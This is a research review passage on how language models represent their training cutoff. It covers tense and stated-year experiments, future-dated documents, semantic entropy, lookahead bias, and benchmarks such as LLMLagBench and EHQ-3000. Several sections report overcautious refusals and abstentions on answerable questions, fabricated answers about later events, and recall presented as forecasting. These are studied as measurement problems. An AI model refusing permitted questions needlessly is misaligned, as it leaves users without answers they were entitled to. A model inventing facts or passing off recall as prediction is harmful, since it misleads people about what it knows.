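If a model has a single representation of the current year, changing that year should affect both its verbs and its answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues first tested this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They fine-tuned the smaller OLMo2 with the prompt "The current year is 2023" and then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

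Nine larger or newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B always correctly stated the year given in the prompt, but their implied year matched it in only 1.1% and 53.3% of cases, respectively. The 53.3% was the best result of any model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the four-billion-parameter Gemma did better on tense than the 27-billion-parameter one.

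The researchers also fine-tuned eight copies of the smaller OLMo2 on examples with shifted years, and they edited the parameters directly. The table gives the results for two of the eight target years.

| Method | Target 1988: stated year | Target 1988: implied year | Target 2058: stated year | Target 2058: implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2058 | 2030 |
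| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2058 | 2050 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2058 | 2022 |
| Editing the implied year | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2060 |

After fine-tuning, the stated year was within one year of all eight targets. The implied year matched the target only for 2029, although it came within three years for 2017 and 2041. For the most distant target, 2223, the implied year was 2022. Each parameter edit worked only for the type of year the researchers aimed to change. One edit made the stated year exactly right for all eight targets but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. The other brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

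An assistant can therefore repeat today's date from its instructions while still writing about that date in the future tense. This may be relevant to deployed assistants that reject the true date, though the experiments did not test that. A correct statement about the date can come from a prompt or a few training examples, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles time elsewhere.

### A boundary in time and a missing fact

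The change of tense shows that a base model encodes a boundary between past and future, usually close to the end of its training data. A model that continues "In 2030 there" with "will be" also avoids presenting an invented event as history. But the change does not show that the model can detect that any particular fact is missing, because a simple table of word counts, which cannot detect missing facts, produces the same change.

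The prompt also states the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried naming an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, more than two years after OLMo2's data end, so a model that dated them correctly should have preferred the present or future tense. All four OLMo2 versions tested preferred the past tense for this and every other event. The test is not decisive, because a sentence that begins "During the" may favour the past tense whatever the event.

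The researchers also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts, a real but outdated answer for 81%, and an invalid answer for 15%. They never declined to answer. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lag in Llama 2, which mostly answered from earlier years such as 2019 despite its 2022 cutoff. A model can therefore use verb tenses that imply one year while giving facts from several earlier years.

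After fine-tuning, the OLMo2 models declined to answer 54% of these questions and gave the current answer to 25%. The base models never declined, so the behaviour came with fine-tuning. Declining can be reasonable when a newer winner may exist, but the test cannot show whether each model's refusals depended on what it knew.

Even without post-training, a model might still express doubt about text it assigns low probability. Chen, Lian and colleagues tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), using a base model trained only on classical Chinese. Its average perplexity was 31 on 92 real historical events and 75 on 92 invented ones. It rose to 133 when a real person did something invented, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. Some of the difference may reflect odd combinations of words, but the model's probabilities contained a signal that could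 have prompted doubt.

The model's writing showed no sign of using that signal. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 3.5% of its continuations on unfamiliar subjects and 8.3% on familiar ones. In classical texts, a minister often declares "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned the formula. Chen and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. They tested eight models in three languages. Invented history was harder than real history for six of them to predict, but none expressed more doubt about unfamiliar subjects.

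A base model can write fluently past its cutoff. Liu gave the main 1840 model a list of Qing reign names ending with the emperor reigning in 1840. The model continued the list with two reign names from the previous dynasty. Given the opening "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses a mid-nineteenth-century word for a train, it explained that the carriage was "so named because it has the force of fire". Liu picked these examples for illustration, but they fit the prediction that a base model will give an answer wherever similar text would contain one.

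## Letting a model write about the future

The tense experiments tested a model's choice of a single verb. A longer text can give more evidence of whether the model recognises the end of its knowledge. An experimenter can ask for a news report, an encyclopedia entry or a textbook chapter dated after the model's cutoff. The model may decline because it has no information about that date, or it may write the text and label it as speculation. It may also report invented events as fact, with names, figures and quotations.

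The technique needs no list of correct answers, but a single document is weak evidence of whether a model knows its limits. A request for a news report dated March 2030 is in effect a request for fiction, so a model can write one without misjudging what it knows. *Time-R1* (2025), for example, deliberately had the model DeepSeek-V3 invent news items for August 2024 to February 2025, showing it three real items from May to July 2024 each time. The study then used the invented items to train another model to predict events, so that the training data would not overlap with the real news in its test.

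Whether an invented event counts as a false claim to knowledge depends on the wording of the request. "Write a short story set in 2030" calls for invention, "What happened in March 2030?" does not, and a request for a dated news report is ambiguous. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by telling the model that it may decline, or by asking afterwards which of the reported events really happened. If the model answers that it made them up, it was probably writing fiction, but if it answers that they happened, it has made a false claim to knowledge.

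### Date tags and research from 2050

The people who proposed future-dated documents were trying to get better writing from models, not to test their self-knowledge. In *GPT learning from smarter texts*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested labelling every training text with its source and true publication date. A story published in 1985 but set in 2034 would carry the label 1985, so the model would not confuse it with a text from 2034. A user could then request a textbook called "Introduction to Fusion Plant Design" with the label 2040. Without the labels, the commenter expected the model to produce rubbish, because it might infer that the title came from a forum comment.

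Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, similarly wanted to obtain AI safety research from a model that predicts text, for example by asking it what an online research forum would contain in 2050. The model could predict what people will really write in 2050, or it could predict a text that someone writes today and dates 2050. The researchers' best guess was that the models of the time mostly did the second. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date.

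They also asked an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when the text gave no obvious clue to the year. This comes closer to a test of self-knowledge, because the model has to judge the document instead of writing it. But its judgements were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of success in the midterm elections dated to years without midterms, and a report of snowy weather in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They removed an example with a future date from their paper because further tests convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real".

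If a model treats a future-dated document as fiction written today, invented events are a good prediction of what the document would contain. Producing them is therefore no evidence of whether the model could tell invented events from real ones. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could encourage real predictions by training a model on text in chronological order, or by labelling each text with its genuine date and web address. Year labels alone did not let Dhingra and colleagues' model report facts that had changed after its training period.

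### Talkie's account of 2026

Readers can compare what Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, wrote about the future with what happened. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reproduces an answer from the makers' website about the world in 2026. Talkie described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railroads, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Fast liners already crossed in under a week by 1930, so the model was probably repeating a much older prediction. Talkie gave no sign that it was guessing, though the answer isn't a fabrication, since the question asked for a forecast.

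Its answer about a second world war was more careful. The answer called one unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but warned of lasting hatreds in Europe and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint.

That answer is hard to interpret as evidence about self-knowledge. According to *Introducing talkie*, the model learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany from later text that the filter missed. So it called the war unlikely even though its training text contained traces of it. The answer's caution may also come from modern models. During post-training, the makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers and trained Talkie on practice conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that such feedback inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic.

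### Measuring disagreement

Sampling many texts from the same prompt is a better test of whether a model has learned a fact than reading one. If the model has learned who won a championship, ten reports on the event should name the same winner. If it is guessing, the winners should vary, however confident each report sounds.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a number. They sample several answers to a question and use a second language model to group them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

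semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of the total probability, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all groups. In the simpler "discrete" version, p is the group's share of the samples.

Suppose a model writes ten news reports about the final of the 2030 football World Cup, and they name four different winners.

| Winner named | Reports | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
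| Brazil | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| France | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Spain | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Argentina | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.28, the same as for 3.6 equally likely answers. If all ten reports named Brazil, p would be 1 and the entropy would be 0. If each named a different country, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions and ten samples per question. They scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers.

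Long documents need an extra step, because two reports may differ only in which facts they include. The researchers split a text into separate factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They asked the original model these questions three more times and checked whether the new answers agreed with the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people, this method separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

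The experimenter calculates the entropy by comparing ten answers, and the model writes each one without seeing the others. High entropy therefore shows that the model's answers are unstable, but not that the model can detect or report this. Farquhar and colleagues go further, concluding that models are better than earlier work had suggested at knowing what they don't know, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats how much a model's answers vary and how certain their wording is as separate quantities, and attributes overconfident hallucinations to a mismatch between them.

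### When agreement and disagreement mislead

No controlled study appears to have applied semantic entropy to future-dated documents. Such a study would have to deal with two weaknesses of the measure.

A model may give the same default guess in all ten samples. If asked about an election in 2028, it might name the current officeholder every time, much as van Adrichem and colleagues' base models mostly gave outdated answers about recurring events. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five samples contain the same wrong answer, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable.

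Recent tests suggest that such agreement is common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) evaluated semantic entropy on seven datasets with models that included GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, between 39% and 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations produced samples that all fell into one group. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

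Part of this weakness may come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether each answer implied the other, which could put two financial summaries with different figures in the same group. On GPT-5.4's summaries, a score that used the degree of similarity directly reached 0.750, against 0.492 for the standard method. But on finance and law questions with no supporting text, which are closest to a test of missing knowledge, the same change raised the score only from 0.507 to 0.538. A score based mainly on the model's token probabilities reached 0.721 on those questions. Still, among the questions where a model hallucinated and its samples all agreed, 21–56% scored as more certain by this measure than the typical question answered without hallucination.

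*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) likewise found that errors that persist when researchers reword the prompt are harder to detect and correct than errors that appear with only some wordings. It calls the persistent errors "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite kind of error, wrong answers that change from sample to sample.

Disagreement can mislead as well, because many futures are possible. A well-informed forecaster who gave Brazil a 40% chance of winning the World Cup would also name Brazil in about four reports out of ten. Similarly, every measure of uncertainty tested in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) rose on questions with several valid answers, although the model wasn't missing any knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to separate the causes of disagreement by having a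 second model read the conflicting answers and decide whether the question was unclear or the first model lacked knowledge. An open future is a third cause, since a question can be clear even when nobody can know the answer.

A controlled study could ask for reports on the same yearly championship for years on both sides of the measured cutoff. For each earlier year, the ten reports should agree on the real winner. If the reports began to disagree at the cutoff, the form of the request could not explain the change, because it would be the same for every year. Bookmakers' odds from before the cutoff would show how much disagreement to expect from an informed forecaster. The researchers would also need to count how many reports included a warning that their contents were speculative, since it is the warnings that would show the model acting on its ignorance.

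### Later knowledge in an earlier document

In the reverse experiment, a model makes predictions from a date before events it has read about. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2-70B the text of a September 2019 investor call by the video company Zoom and asked it to predict the company's risks for the following year. Its list included the "COVID-19 pandemic". Across calls by various companies from September to November 2019, 6.8% of the outputs contained the term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist.

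A less explicit sign was that the model referred to a pandemic or disease outbreak 3.6 times as often when predicting risks for 2020 as when predicting risks for 2019. In another test, a language model picked the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies with 70–80% accuracy. Such results are supposed to be nearly impossible to predict, so the model was presumably using information about them from its training data.

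A model can therefore recall an outcome while appearing to forecast it. Sarkar and Vafa stress that their tests can detect later knowledge but can't rule it out, since a text without an obvious anachronism may still draw on it. The low rate is another reason to draw many samples. If every call had the same 6.8% chance of producing the term, a set of ten samples would include it only about half the time.

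Their results also complicate the use of undated prompts, because deleting the date from a long document doesn't stop a model from working it out. When the researchers removed company names from the calls, the model still identified 70% of the companies. When they removed the dates, the years it inferred had a correlation of 0.79 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A short question may contain fewer clues.

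### Forecasting and recall

A model can often guess the outcome of an event better than chance, even without any knowledge of the event. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured this with Daily Oracle, a set of nearly 30,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and September 2024. All the questions are phrased as forecasts, such as which baseball player will be declared injured before a New York Mets game in late May 2024. A question tests recall if the model's training data include the outcome, and forecasting if the data end earlier.

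The table shows the average yearly change in accuracy, as a percentage of the previous year's accuracy.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | True/false, before | True/false, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −6.26 | −12.82 | −4.77 | −11.97 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −4.23 | −18.47 | −5.83 | −1.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −2.21 | −1.25 | −1.95 | −6.50 |
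| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | +0.14 | −0.46 | −4.33 | −3.43 |

GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell much faster after its cutoff than before, as expected when a model has to forecast instead of recall. But its true/false accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. The decline before the cutoff fits the argument that training data has thin coverage of the most recent months. Missing facts don't explain all of the decline, because most models also did worse on later questions when given the source article.

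GPT-4 still answered 51% of the 2024 multiple-choice questions correctly, twice the rate expected from random guessing. Some of this may be real forecasting. Dai and colleagues suggest that the wrong options, which a language model wrote, may be less plausible than the right ones. Some answers were also available years ahead, such as the number of American states that the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had already calculated.

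Accuracy can even fall because a model declines to answer questions beyond its knowledge, which is the behaviour a test of self-knowledge looks for. The prompts told models to avoid replies such as "I cannot predict the future", and the researchers counted any refusal as wrong. Mixtral 8x7B's true/false accuracy fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2024, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it refused more often. The refusals may have been justified, but they could also have been a reaction to the dates in the questions.

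Asking a model whether a described event will happen separates recall from guessing even less well. Nako and Jatowt (2025), in *Navigating Tomorrow*, collected more than 5,000 event descriptions, half from real news and half invented by Llama 2 7B. They asked six models whether each event was likely to occur in a given month, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. The models did only slightly worse on events after their cutoffs. Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 60.0%, and Llama 2 7B's from 64.7% to 64.2%.

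This small difference probably means that the models were judging plausibility on both sides of the cutoff. Llama 2 7B had the highest accuracy after the cutoff, but it had also written the invented events, so familiarity with their style may have affected its score. The cutoff date itself is doubtful for the Mistral models. Nako and Jatowt give it as September 2023, while Paleka and colleagues note that the models' developer doesn't report one.

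The other four models answered "no" to almost everything and accepted at most 13% of the real events, even those from before their cutoffs. Nako and Jatowt attribute this to safety training that makes models cautious. But a model that answers "no" is predicting that the event will not happen, and the question gave it no way to say that it did not know.

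## Question sets about later events and invented things

Researchers can accept "I don't know" as a reply and count it separately from wrong answers, so that the model isn't forced to guess. If the questions cover several years, researchers can see when the model stops answering correctly and whether it then abstains or makes up answers.

### Finding where right answers stop

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench, a set of questions about news from January 2021 to October 2025. They sampled about 80,000 news items, grouped each day's items by topic and chose stories that ten outlets, on average, had reported. After they checked the drafted questions by hand, about seven remained for each week.

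The question set includes only questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, though a model can still guess some of them correctly. One question is which of two named players won a tennis semi-final, so a model with no information has a 50% chance of being right.

The prompt instructs the model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the reply with the reference answer and gives 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders, with Cohen's kappa at 0.81 and 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It still makes mistakes, and may, for example, give credit to a reply that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although he died in March of that year.

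To find the measured cutoff, the researchers put the scores in order of event date and run an algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into stretches with different averages. More breaks always fit the scores better, so the algorithm charges a penalty for each one. In its usual form for finding changes in an average, it minimises

total cost = squared deviations from each stretch's average + penalty × number of breaks

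Suppose ten questions in date order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Their average is 1, and the squared deviations from it add up to 8. A break after the fifth question gives averages of 1.8 and 0.2 and lowers the sum by 6.4, to 1.6. A second break would lower it by only about 0.13 more. With any penalty between those two amounts, the algorithm places exactly one break.

PELT found two breaks in most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The second break is close to the model's reported cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of training, after which Anthropic made more selective updates.

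That explanation of the first break is doubtful, because models from nine developers, including Google, Meta and Amazon, all have a break between February 19 and 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point. The questions may become harder after that week, or a source that all nine use may contain less text from then on. The last break is better evidence of where a model's knowledge ends, since it varies much more between models.

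Pęzik and colleagues' online leaderboard, which includes newer models, gives some support to the argument that a model's knowledge declines before its reported cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 has a reported cutoff of August 2025, but its average score fell from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025 and 0 for June. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell more abruptly, from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025, the month of its reported cutoff. Each monthly average is based on only about 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

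### What replaces the right answers

After the last break, models differed greatly in how often they abstained. Google's small Gemma 3 4B abstained on 13% of the questions, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 99%. Both had the same instruction to write "I don't know" when they lacked the answer.

GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters OpenAI has published, usually kept answering. Its only break is in September 2023, when its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 and its abstention rate rose from 5.9% to 32.2%. An average of 0.19 means that at most 19% of the later questions earned any points. Since the model abstained on another 32.2%, it gave answers that earned nothing on at least 49%.

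OpenAI's reported cutoff for this model is July 2024, ten months after the break. Both dates may reasonably describe a gradual decline. On the leaderboard, the model averaged 0.79 for events in 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The points for 2025 probably come mainly from lucky guesses and grading errors. Since the 2024 average is about twice as high, the model seems to have some knowledge of 2024, as the reported cutoff would imply.

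Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more likely to fabricate answers about later events. Within the Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model abstained on 46% of questions after its last break, compared with 13% for the four-billion-parameter model. But size does not explain the differences between families. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 81% and Mistral's Ministral 8B on 92%, far more than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

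Post-training is a more likely explanation, and a comparison of two related models supports it. Mistral Small 3.2 abstained on nearly every question about 2025, attempting only 15 answers and getting them all wrong. PLLuM, a version of the same model with further training, gave fully correct answers to 20 of 252 post-cutoff questions, gave partly correct answers to about 11%, and scored zero on 81%. The researchers attribute the fully correct answers to guesses and grading errors, so the further training seems to have made the model abstain less without adding much knowledge of 2025. However, some of PLLuM's zeros may be abstentions, so its scores don't directly measure how often it fabricated answers.

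### The dates that models give

Pęzik and colleagues also asked the models for their own cutoffs. At least 20 of the 34 models with a measured break gave a date earlier than their last break, and nine gave a later one. Models therefore tend to place their cutoff too early, as expected from the thinning argument.

Some models may instead have learned to give September 2021 as their cutoff from ChatGPT's replies in their training text, where the date would have appeared very often. It is the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-OSS-120B gave this date, which is two years before its measured cutoff and almost three before its reported one. GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 also gave it, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of its two answers.

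A model's stated cutoff can also match the official one without describing what the model knows. All four Llama models in the test gave the exact cutoff that Meta reports, but their last measured breaks came three to nine months earlier. Meta presumably supplied the date in post-training or in the models' standard instructions.

### Later events compared with invented things

LLMLagBench cannot show whether a model abstains on later events because they are recent or because it is cautious about anything unfamiliar. EHQ-3000, the question set from Şenol and colleagues, allows a comparison because it contains 750 questions of each of four kinds: post-cutoff events, invented things, obscure facts, and values that the researchers blacked out of a document. The post-cutoff questions cover politics, science and technology, sports, world events and economics, with 150 on each.

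A program sorts each reply into one of four classes. The model may abstain, give a hedged answer, give a right answer without qualification or give a wrong one without qualification. With n replies in total, the first two scores are

restraint = (abstentions + hedged answers) / n

avoided falsehoods = 1 − (unqualified wrong answers / n)

The two scores differ by the share of correct answers given without qualification. Nobody can correctly answer a question about an invented institute or recover a blacked-out value, so the scores are identical on the half of the question set made up of such questions.

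The third score is calibration. After each reply, the researchers ask for the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They sort the unqualified answers into ten groups by confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (group's share of the answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 40 answers at 90% confidence, of which 30% are right, and 10 answers at 50% confidence, of which 40% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, and its calibration score is also 0.50. The composite score is 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoided falsehoods + 0.25 × calibration. The table gives the results for five of the 14 models.

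| Model | Restraint | Avoided falsehoods | Calibration | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A model can do well on one part of the composite score and badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 held back most often of all 14 models, but its confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were right. GPT-5.4-mini rarely held back, yet it had the second-best calibration. The weights reflect Şenol and colleagues' judgement that stating a falsehood without qualification does the most harm. When they gave restraint and calibration equal weight, models moved by up to four places in the ranking.

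Only 4.8% of replies to post-cutoff questions were correct and unqualified, compared with 23.6% for obscure facts. The restraint and avoided-falsehood scores are therefore almost the same for later events, and a model can avoid false statements about them only by holding back. On average, models scored higher on post-cutoff questions than on obscure facts, which had the lowest mean composite score (0.40), and lower than on blacked-out documents, which had the highest (0.68). Composite scores varied most across models on questions about invented things, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93.

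Models that did well on later events also did well on invented things, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.82 between later events and obscure facts, and 0.91 between invented things and obscure facts. Scores on blacked-out documents showed no clear relationship with scores on the other three sets. Their correlation with scores on later events was −0.21, with a wide margin of error. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first on the documents but tenth on invented things.

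These results suggest a shared tendency to hold back on unfamiliar questions, with little sign of a separate ability to recognise events after the cutoff. The tendency could come from detecting that a memory is missing, which would help with all three kinds of question, or from general caution. Part of the correlation may also come from one company's approach to post-training, because four of the 14 models are Anthropic's and they took the top four places overall.

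The program's sorting adds another uncertainty. Two people who independently sorted 560 replies agreed closely (kappa 0.91), but the program agreed much less with the final human labels (kappa 0.41). It scored restraint 0.14 too low on average, and its errors favoured the Claude models over the others by 0.12. The same four models still ranked highest when the researchers used the human labels.

Şenol and colleagues excluded every reply for which the provider reported any reasoning, the intermediate text that many recent models write before answering. This kept conditions equal, but it meant that many of the strongest models were not tested the way people now use them. The time between the training cutoff and the later events also varies by model. An event in 2026 comes years after Claude 3 Haiku's cutoff but may come only months after a newer model's.

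### Outdated answers and the effect of reasoning

The correct answers to other questions have changed since the model was trained. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes such questions in its 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. The other reasons to abstain include false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows.

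One study tested for outdated knowledge with FreshQA, a question set whose maintainers regularly update the answers. It compared the versions from October 28 and December 18, 2024, which fall before and after the latest training cutoff among the models tested. If an answer had changed between the two versions, models were expected to abstain. Models that were more accurate on FreshQA tended to abstain less on these questions. On mathematics problems with missing information, however, the more accurate models tended to abstain more.

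The FreshQA labels make a perfect score almost impossible. If one sporting record fell in November 2024 and another stood, a model should abstain only on the question about the first, but a model trained earlier cannot tell which record fell. It could sensibly warn that either answer may be out of date, but that warning would count as an error on the second question. A question whose answer changed before October 2024 also counts as answerable, even for a model whose training data ended in 2023. The test can therefore show that models rarely question old information, but it is a poor measure of how well they identify which information is old.

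Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason with the ordinary assistants they were made from. The reasoning models were s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5 32B, and a DeepSeek R1 model built on Llama 3.3 70B. On questions that called for abstention, they abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants. Letting s1.1 write more reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics and science questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

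The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning even when their final answer was definite. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like a failure of control more than of monitoring. Results from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, support that reading. Training on example dialogues and human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but the last stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced it, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised the rate again without causing many more unwarranted abstentions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

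### When an extra option prompts abstention

The wording of a question can also make a model abstain when it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems in which they had to judge a conclusion true or false from a set of premises. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. On four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, the same addition had little effect.

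When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often, so the word's meaning hardly mattered. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, they replied in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem was impossible for anyone to answer.

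The researchers then removed the extra option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. This time about 66% of the answers were right. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered all along, but guessing alone would give 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2

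An accuracy of 66% gives k = 0.32. On that simple assumption, the models could solve about a third of these problems and had no usable answer to the rest. Their abstentions were therefore far from random. They also chose "Unknown" much more often when the premises did not settle the question.

These were logic problems with all the necessary information in the prompt, and "Unknown" can mean that the premises do not determine the answer. A model that wrongly chooses it may have made a logical mistake without expressing any doubt about its own knowledge. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with questions about events after a model's training cutoff. It would be a useful check on LLMLagBench, whose prompt offers "I don't know" as a reply.

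### Abstaining on the right questions

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B abstained on 87% of the questions in LLMLagBench, including those about earlier events, and scored so poorly throughout that PELT found no break. An abstention rate on post-cutoff questions therefore needs to be compared with the rate on questions the model can answer.

The figures from Pęzik and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison for four models.

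| Model | Abstained before the first break | Abstained after the last break | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% | 66.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% | 26.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% | 12.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 abstained more often than Grok-4 on later events, but Grok-4 had a slightly larger gap between its abstention rates on later and earlier events. A model that abstained at random would have a gap of zero. The comparison is rough because a model may not have learned some of the earlier facts, so some of its abstentions on them are justified. To count only the unjustified ones, researchers would have to ask those questions again without allowing an abstention, as Ling and colleagues did, and then correct for lucky guesses.

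A difference between the periods also does not show how the model told them apart. Many LLMLagBench questions include the date of the event, so the model could have compared dates.

Şenol and colleagues ran a matching control only for the blacked-out documents. They restored the missing values in 259 documents and asked the same questions. Across all the models, 96.6% of replies withheld an answer when the value was missing and 99.2% were correct when it was present, so blanket refusal cannot explain the result. They did not ask matching questions about earlier events to compare with those about later events, so a high score on the latter could reflect recognition of missing knowledge, excessive caution or both.

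### Models of late 2026

The most recent public figures come from tests of general knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), models answer difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention neither raises nor lowers it. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions.

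Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and abstained or answered partially on the other 9%, which would make its hallucination rate about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have rates of 4%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test a year earlier, it noted that the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The next table shows how the mix of right and wrong answers has changed since then. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the September 2026 results of Artificial Analysis. Percentages marked "about" are derived from the test's definitions.

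| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | about 33% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

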